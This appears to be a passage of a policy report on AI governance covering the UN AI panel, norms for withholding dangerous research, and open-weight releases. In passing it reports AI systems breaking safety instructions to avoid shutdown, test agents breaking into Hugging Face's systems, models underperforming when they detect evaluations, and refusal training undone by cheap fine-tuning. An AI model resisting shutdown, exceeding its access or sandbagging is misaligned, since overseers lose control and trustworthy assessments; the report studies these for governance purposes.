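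Neither the UN panel nor the network has the full support of both the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. The US government opposes the UN panel, although experts from both countries sit on it. The United States belongs to the network, but China does not. The UN panel is also barred from covering military topics, so it cannot assess one of the strongest reasons for states to race.

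### What the UN panel found

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
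- governance and reliability

The panel's main conclusion is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than people can measure or govern them. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test researchers designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. According to one study the panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

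Control over the technology is highly concentrated. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. The panel warns that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to make their own assessments of the most capable models.

The panel also says where the evidence is too weak for a conclusion. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. Studies suggest that AI is making it easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons, but the panel considers the extent of this risk poorly understood. It found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from laws to voluntary commitments, but little evidence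 of whether they work.

This leaves governments with what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. They need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. They cannot recall a model whose weights are already public, for example, even if later research shows it to be dangerous. If they act early, however, they may impose costly rules to prevent a harm that would never have happened.

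The panel cites Bengio and colleagues for the dilemma. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, so agreement between the two bodies' reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups.

Governments could reduce the dilemma by deciding in advance what evidence would lead them to act. According to AISI's summary, the French institute in the network advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. If governments did the same, a new finding could trigger a measure they had already discussed.

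### Independence and government support

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and they largely won. The panel's findings do not need approval from governments or the UN.

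The panel can therefore publish conclusions that an IPCC-style approval session might have weakened, but governments can dismiss those conclusions more easily because they never agreed to the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which a separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. The footnotes would show where governments disagreed without letting them rewrite the science, although a report full of objections might have less influence.

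The panel's independence from companies and donors is a separate problem. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticises the panel for not disclosing how much its named donors gave or explaining how it settles disagreements. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed.

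These ties do not prove that anyone influenced a finding. A panel without anyone from industry would lose useful knowledge, and the United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific bodies draw on the private sector while avoiding conflicts of interest. Members must disclose their interests, but outsiders can judge whether the panel has avoided such conflicts only if it publishes the disclosures and its rules for handling them. When the Assembly appointed the members, the British representative similarly urged them to publish how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion.

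### Speed and breadth

The UN panel published its preliminary report about 17 weeks after its first meeting. The minimum review periods for an IPCC report add up to 22 weeks, not counting the time needed to write it.

Even this is slow compared with AI development. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. At that pace, it would announce about 25 versions in a cycle as long as the IPCC's sixth. An annual report is a much better fit, but it also dates quickly. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows three- to eightfold in a year. The score of 45 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam was out of date within five months, when Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent with tools.

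Shorter briefs help the UN Scientific Panel on AI keep up with events. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief the panel published on the breach on 21 September, concluded that stopping this incident was no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents. The panel released the brief before editing was complete, and such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Such a brief seems adequate as early advice on a specific event but a poor basis for a treaty that states expect to keep for decades.

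The panel's breadth also makes it harder to work quickly. Its forty members cover everything from farming to cybersecurity and have little time for each subject, while the International AI Safety Report has a narrower scope and more contributors. But a narrow report on dangerous capabilities would offer less to the many countries whose main worry is that AI works badly in their languages or leaves them dependent on foreign companies. Covering more subjects probably helps the panel keep their support. The panel could update its findings on some subjects more often than on others, because evidence on employment takes years to gather, while a test of a new model can be out of date in months.

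### Evidence that companies hold

AI researchers often need a developer's help to study a model, because the developer controls it and knows how it was made, whereas climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission. The UN Scientific Panel on AI points out that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results that companies choose to share. Because the panel's job is to review existing research, its work has the same gaps.

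The problem would remain even if companies were completely honest, because some models can recognise when they are being tested and may perform worse than they could on an assessment of dangerous abilities. Researchers are developing ways to look for deception inside a model, but they need access to its internal workings, which only the developer can grant for closed models.

Government institutes can fill part of the gap by testing models themselves, and then have to decide how much to publish. The Canadian institute in the network argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. This is sensible, but outside scientists then cannot fully check the results that matter most. An international panel could help if some of its members had confidential access to both the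 tests and the models, and could report publicly on whether the conclusions were sound.

### Whether panels move policy

The ozone panels are good evidence that assessments can change policy. The IPCC has also clearly affected some national laws. In October 2018, a week after the IPCC published a special report on warming of 1.5°C, the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the country's emissions target. Parliament adopted a target of net zero by 2050 the following year.

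Expert panels could delay policy, because governments can use an unfinished assessment as a reason to wait and can argue over its timetable, as they have in the IPCC. Global emissions have continued to rise through more than three decades of IPCC reports, but this is weak evidence that the reports caused delay, because a country can accept every finding and still free-ride on the cuts that others make. A panel helps most when states disagree about the facts, and can do much less when they agree on the facts but gain by not acting.

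AI presents both obstacles. The UN panel can narrow disagreements about whether current safeguards work, but its findings do not remove the commercial and military rewards for moving first. It also cannot yet tell governments at what level of capability people would lose control of AI.

Governments can agree on limits before the science is settled. They signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had firmly established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They started with limits they could accept and scheduled regular reviews to adjust them as the science improved. An AI agreement could do the same, with reviews every few months instead of every four years and the power to loosen limits as well as tighten them.

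## Deciding which research findings to publish

A scientific panel can assess only the findings that researchers share, usually by publishing them. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described this sharing as one of the basic norms of science. In his account, a discovery belongs to the whole scientific community, and the discoverer can claim only recognition for it.

The norm of publishing openly lets scientists check one another's results and build on them without repeating the work. Because credit goes to whoever publishes first, they also have a reason to publish quickly. Publication can reduce suspicion between rival countries too, since a government that can read about foreign research has less need to guess at it. But people who want to misuse a finding can also read it.

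### The Bermuda Principles

The Human Genome Project, in which publicly funded laboratories in six countries sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, turned the norm of sharing data into a rule. Biologists normally released data when they published an article, but from 1992 the project's American funders required laboratories to release it within six months of producing it. In February 1996, about fifty scientists and officials met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would release every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters, preferably daily, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately.

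*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily release of DNA sequence data to biologists studying a nematode worm, who had long shared unfinished data to catch errors and avoid duplicating work. Daily release also made it harder to patent genes whose function nobody knew, and stopped the largest sequencing centres from exploiting the data before anyone else saw them. Some scientists objected. The geneticist Maynard Olson boycotted the Bermuda meeting and later said researchers needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a machine was running properly.

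The agreement had no legal force of its own, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing and made rapid release a condition of their grants. A laboratory that refused risked exclusion from the most prestigious project in biology. Each centre also faced what one director called "punishment by public humiliation": it had to report how much of its promised sequence it had delivered, and could reserve new regions only up to about three times what it had released the year before.

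Practice was looser than the rule, and in 1997 some centres were still releasing data only every quarter. The NIH could not forbid patents, because American law let grant recipients keep the rights to their inventions, so it discouraged patenting and watched for violations. Even so, release within weeks or months was a large change. That change depended on two funders who controlled nearly all the money, and nobody has similar power over frontier AI developers, which raise their own money.

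### What restrictions cost

The private company Celera competed with the public project to sequence the human genome. Between 2001 and 2003, it required firms to pay for its data and to negotiate licences for products based on genes it had sequenced first. The data on each gene became free once the public project sequenced it too. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) compared 1,682 such genes with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. About 3 per cent of Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others.

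Celera's genes might have been less promising, so Williams also tested whether research on a gene increased once the restrictions ended, and whether genes that Celera held for longer attracted less research. Across all the tests, the restrictions reduced later research and product development by an estimated 20 to 30 per cent. That is a large effect for a mild restriction, since anyone could view the data and academics could use them freely for non-commercial work. But the prospect of selling data may also have led Celera to sequence the genome and sped up the sequencing overall, a benefit the estimate leaves out.

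The First World War did far more damage to scientific exchange. It cut Allied scientists off from those in Germany and its allies, and the Allied side kept up a boycott after the war. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018), a study of papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930, found that the share of citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall similarly, which suggests that scientists had not seen the newer work, rather than that they refused to cite it.

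Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the best research from the enemy camp, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. The result held when they controlled for deaths and other effects of the war.

Governments can also order secrecy. During the Second World War the US patent office told inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in every 25. It lifted nearly all the orders together in November 1945, so inventions from 1940 had usually stayed secret for years and those from 1945 for only months. Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to measure the effect of longer secrecy. Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, secret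 patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for age and field. The gap came mostly from citations in the first few years and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work rather than permanently prevented it.

Gross found no such effect among the government's research contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with approved people. Contractors differed from other firms in other ways, such as having the government as a customer, but the result suggests that sharing within a trusted group may prevent some of the harm from secrecy.

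The orders also seem to have kept the secrets from the public. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become much more common in other patents and in books until 1945. Spies may still have learned the secrets. None of these studies measures how much harm secrecy prevented, so its drawbacks are much better documented than its benefits.

### When scientists have held findings back

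In early 1939 physicists suspected that splitting uranium might start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February, proposing that nobody publish on the subject if the suspicion proved correct. He had no authority over anyone. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project, leading American and British physicists agreed to hold back. Joliot refused, apparently because an American letter had gone to a journal before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Publication continued for about another year, and in January 1940 a review of fission research cited nearly a hundred papers.

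A later attempt worked better because it involved the journals. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published. According to the historian Weart, self-censorship became fairly complete more than a year after the first attempt. When researchers discovered plutonium that December, they still sent letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war (Inference, 2021). *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes three physicists writing to each other in 1946 about whether it was time to publish. Depositing a paper with a journal lets scientists prove that they were first without making their findings public.

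When Joliot's group published a key measurement in April 1939, German scientists responded within days by writing to their government about nuclear explosives. Scientists later withheld fission research more effectively, but its absence was also a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American work on fission had vanished from the journals, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

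In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December a US government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The journals waited, and in February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization preferred to publish in full after a delay, partly because the details could help laboratories recognise dangerous strains in nature. Nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to people who needed them. The board reversed its recommendation in March after reading revised papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

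The restriction lasted about half a year. No one is known to have misused the papers, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was wise, because few people could have repeated the work and a rare disaster may not have happened yet. The board became involved only after the teams had finished their experiments and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. A review before the work began would have left more choices open.

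Computer security researchers routinely delay publishing the flaws they find in programs. They tell the program's maker privately, wait for a repair and then publish. The wait is often about a month, although Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days. Without a fixed deadline, a company could postpone publication forever and would have less reason to repair the flaw.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* why disclosing software flaws works. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might also have found the flaw on their own. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems, building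 by building.

### Whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe turn these comparisons into a general test. Publishing helps attackers only if they would not have obtained the knowledge otherwise and can use it. It therefore most helps attackers of moderate ability, who can apply a finding but could not have made it. Publishing helps defenders if they did not already know about the danger, a good defence exists and they can spread it at reasonable cost.

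A new idea is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while working code is more useful to less skilled people. Researchers can therefore publish an idea and hold back the code, although others may soon write their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Scientists sometimes defend publication by saying that another group will publish soon anyway, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence because every group can use it.

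"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will make people less secure in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits, which a software update can't fix. Criminals have, for example, imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone to obtain money. People could stop trusting familiar voices, but that would seriously disrupt normal life. Automatic detection is also an incomplete defence. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that after they removed the articles their detector caught, the detector had more trouble with the rest.

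The conclusion fits some AI research better than others. If an AI system finds flaws in ordinary software, its makers can repair them much as they repair flaws that people find. The test covers only security, so a finding that fails it might still be worth publishing for its benefits to medicine or the economy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more concerned about competition than misuse. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he expects openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people can use existing techniques. In the long term, publishing scientific methods and source code could narrow the gap between competitors. A developer with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety and stay ahead, but it would fall behind if publication had cut its lead to two months. Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives the same result.

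One benefit of openness, Bostrom argues, is that it makes it harder for one company or government to monopolise advanced AI. He also thinks openness about safety methods and a developer's goals is plausibly good in both the short and the long term. The value of secrecy depends heavily on whether a developer with a long lead would use that lead to work on safety. If the developer would use the time to extend its lead, secrecy would concentrate power without making anyone safer.

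OpenAI tested some of these ideas in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing text. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and reviews, so it withheld the largest versions at first and released them in stages over nine months. Before the full release, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model. Far more capable models are now widely available, so the episode matters mainly as a precedent. The delay gave researchers a few months to study the risk, but it could not stop others with enough skill and money from reproducing the model.

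### What frontier developers now publish

AI companies used to publish their main technical advances. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a public paper in 2017. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or data, and the company cited competition and safety as its reasons. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic survey that scores how much developers disclose about their models, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The survey's criteria and the companies it covered also changed, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

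Companies still publish a lot of safety research, some of it unflattering. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how the two rivals tested each other's models and reported the results. Anthropic found that one OpenAI model was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, while other OpenAI models were more vulnerable to misuse.

Bostrom's analysis would support roughly this division, in which companies publish safety research and keep their methods for making models more capable secret. But the companies also have a commercial reason to hide those methods, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is keeping a method secret because it is dangerous or because it is valuable.

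### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers little. Publication also helped cryptographers decide which methods to trust.

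The companies treated a later discovery differently. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

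Shevlane and Dafoe's test supports withholding the methods. Anyone who had them might attack systems still in use, and defenders can switch to the new standards without them. There is also no quick fix, because organisations have to replace the encryption itself, and the two companies had originally expected their own replacement to take several years.

However, withholding the details probably delays others for only a limited time. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, so a third may well do the same, and the statement notes that American laboratories are not the only ones. Other researchers also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies had to accept this because organisations would be unlikely to hurry to replace their encryption without a reason.

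Secrecy makes the warning harder to judge. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that US agencies described the danger inconsistently on 2 December. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while its joint statement with two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. The article also objects that two companies and the officials they consult now control knowledge about the whole internet's security. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the United States, but most countries still have to rely on the word of two governments and two companies.

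Some findings can be verified without being published. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack such as the one on HAWK is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it forges signatures on messages of their choice. A company that wanted to keep its code secret could ask outsiders to choose the messages, then send them the forged signatures. This would not work for an attack that is still too slow to run, which would need a mathematical proof that experts would have to read in confidence.

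### A procedure for deciding

A laboratory can first separate a finding into its conclusion, explanation, method, and code or data. For each part, it should ask who could use it to do harm they could not already do, and who could use it to prevent harm. If publication would mainly help defenders, or would hardly help attackers, the laboratory should publish. The table suggests defaults for other cases.

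| Finding | Publish at once | Share in confidence | Publish the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method for making AI safer | Everything, unless it shows how to defeat a safeguard | Any such details, with other developers | When developers have fixed the safeguard |
| A software flaw with a quick repair | Nothing | Full details, with the software's maker | After a fixed period of one to three months |
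| A weakness that takes years to repair | Its existence and what people should do | Evidence, with independent experts in several countries | When most users have changed systems |
| A way to cause serious harm with no good defence | Only what policymakers need | Details, with the few people working on a defence | Only if a defence becomes available |

Every restriction should have an end date or a condition for ending it. American wartime secrecy orders had neither a fixed term nor a means of appeal, and Gross quotes an official of the time who saw a "natural tendency" to play it safe and leave them in place. The law that replaced them in 1951 limited each order to one year unless an agency asked for a renewal, and allowed inventors to appeal. AI developers could adopt the same rule. They could also deposit withheld papers with a journal or a government institute, so that researchers don't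 lose credit by waiting.

No laboratory should decide alone whether to publish a dangerous finding. If ten laboratories make the same dangerous discovery, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will publish it. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Joliot's refusal to withhold his fission results in 1939 shows how one dissenter can undo everyone else's restraint. Laboratories can reduce the danger by agreeing in advance to consult one another and to follow the majority even when they disagree, as Enrico Fermi did when his colleagues in New York wanted to keep fission secret.

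Companies and governments have interests that could distort the decision to publish. A company may call a finding dangerous to keep it from competitors, and a government that learns of a weakness in encryption may want to use it for spying before others fix it. Independent reviewers with confidential access to the findings would be a check on both. For findings that affect people everywhere, the reviewers should come from more than one country. The network of government AI institutes could supply some of them, but China is not a member, so Chinese users of the same software and encryption would have to be warned another way.

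## Deciding whether to release AI model weights

Unlike a published method, published weights give anyone a working model, and the developer can't take the copies back.

A closed model runs on its developer's computers and users reach it through an interface, so the developer can watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, ban users, strengthen a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's testing institute, points out that a developer permanently gives up these options when it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo this training easily. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undid it by fine-tuning a model (training it a little further) on as few as ten examples,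 for less than $0.20.

Hardware only partly limits who can run a released model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. But people can rent suitable machines, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for such a card match frontier performance within a year.

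### Degrees of access

Developers can choose between several levels of access.

| Access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Everything | The strongest unreleased models |
| Vetted organisations | Use the model, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Who uses it and for what | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Public interface | Use the model with its safeguards | Monitoring, blocking and withdrawal | Claude Fable 5.2 |
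| Interface with fine-tuning | Also train the model further on their own data | The same, but users can weaken its refusals | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Download under a restrictive licence | Run and alter the model | Only a legal claim against people who break the terms | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Download under a permissive licence | Run and alter it for almost any purpose | Almost nothing | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Weights, data and training code | Also study how the developer made it | Almost nothing | A Swiss public model |

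A developer loses the most control over a model when someone first downloads its weights. A licence may deter a company that has assets to lose, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal who runs the model in private.

A developer can move down this table in stages, but it can't move back up after publishing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own interface from 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported on 23 July that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Nothing obliged Moonshot to respond. The company again left a short interval before publishing the weights of its next model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced interface access in October and weights within twelve days.

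### How far open models are behind

Most recent measurements put the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The newest general estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. Raschka takes an open model's score and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

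AISI measures hacking ability separately. It compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measured by | Date | Ability tested | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General, for DeepSeek V4 Pro only | 8 months |
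| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general ranking of text models. A week later, the joint British and American test found K3 well behind in hacking. K3 turned none of the 41 flaws it was given in the software behind the Chrome browser into full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, or train on their questions by accident, so the private ones are probably the better guide.

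Extrapolating from one index is also unreliable. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a trend line until the gap reached zero on that date, then showed that the average gap across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for 3 December, when the trend line predicted no gap. The true gap is probably longer than any of these estimates, because they leave out closed models that companies have not released.

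### The case for release

Both sides of the debate over open weights have better evidence now than in 2023 and 2024, when there was little evidence of either harm or benefit. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in July 2024 that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions, and recommended monitoring the risks.

Some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires access to the weights. Developers could share them confidentially with vetted researchers, but each company would then choose who could scrutinize its models.

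Open weights also let people build things that no company would sell them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. For many countries the alternative is to rent AI from abroad. Gomes cites a count that found only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the chips that AI needs. Mozilla's examples involve small or specialised models, so a rule that covered only the most dangerous models would not restrict these uses.

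Competition from open-weight models lowers prices. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Open weights also protect users from losing a model they rely on, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. Anthropic's customers lost models they relied on when government directives forced the company to pull earlier versions of Fable and Mythos.

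Countries that adopt open models still depend on the United States and China, however, because the best open models come from China and their next versions will too. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese, but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. Users can retrain a model to remove some of this censorship, but as Gomes acknowledges, running someone else's model does not give a country the means to train its own.

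Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that openness also helps defenders. He told the UN Security Council that his team tried to use closed American models to respond to the breach by OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct legitimate security work, but weaker evidence for publishing weights, because Hugging Face could also have solved the problem by arranging vetted access to a closed model before the attack.

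### The case against release

Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers Delangue's argument overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. He would keep dangerous capabilities closed.

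The clearest evidence for his concern appeared in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, while anyone can download Kimi. Martin (2026) notes in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and a simulation can't show how many real attacks will follow.

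Moonshot tried to make the model safer before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data, and Maier describes how the company measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attack code. This may have helped, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how well the model would have done without these changes. The released model can still break into simulated company networks. Even so, removing a dangerous ability is more promising than teaching a model to refuse, because an attacker would have to train the ability back in.

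Release also helps rivals catch up, because they can build on the finished model. If the race model is right, a narrower lead makes the leader less careful. For now this is mainly an argument against the leading American companies publishing their best models. A developer that is already months behind gives the leaders little by publishing its weights, although it helps everyone further back.

### China's open models and the distillation dispute

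China uses open models to win support abroad. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, China pitches the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", a remark aimed partly at American controls on chip exports. For a government that can't train its own models, a free download is a more tangible offer than a promise of safety. Using open models to win support also makes it harder for China to accept a ban on open weights, even if its own experts came to favour one.

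The United States has not adopted a ban either. According to Mozilla, the government debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December.

The two governments disagree more sharply about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models.

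How much distillation has helped narrow the gap is uncertain. Reuters cites one US official who said Washington considered it the main reason, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Moonshot credits K3.1 Pro's gains to much more computing power in the later stages of training, but it has been accused of distillation, which gives it a reason not to mention the practice.

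The dispute matters for decisions about release because distillation requires only a model's answers. A developer can therefore lose part of its lead by selling access, even if it keeps the weights secret. It can close suspicious accounts, but it can fully prevent distillation only by not selling access at all.

### Where the open-weight paradox holds

Gomes argues that restricting open weights may make the world less safe, because people who can't legally download a capable model will turn to informal copies, unapproved tools and foreign suppliers, where nobody can monitor what they do. Closed models don't solve the problem either, since the fine-tuning experiment also worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gomes would instead build safeguards into AI chips so that they could record large training runs and prove that their owners had followed agreed rules, with an international body overseeing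 them.

The argument holds when only one country restricts open weights. If the United States banned them today, the ban would stop Amazon from publishing Ergo's successors but leave the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro available to everyone. The argument also holds for models that are already public, because no law can retrieve their weights.

Gomes's argument about displacement is less convincing for a limit that every leading developer accepted, because users could not switch to an equally capable open model if nobody had published one. The evidence is also indirect. It includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade controls, but neither involved a restriction on weights, and neither shows that evasion did more harm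 than the controls prevented.

Users can weaken the refusals of a model whose weights are released, and also those of a closed model if its developer sells fine-tuning. But the closed model's developer can inspect their training data, monitor how they use the altered model and shut it off, none of which is possible with a downloaded copy.

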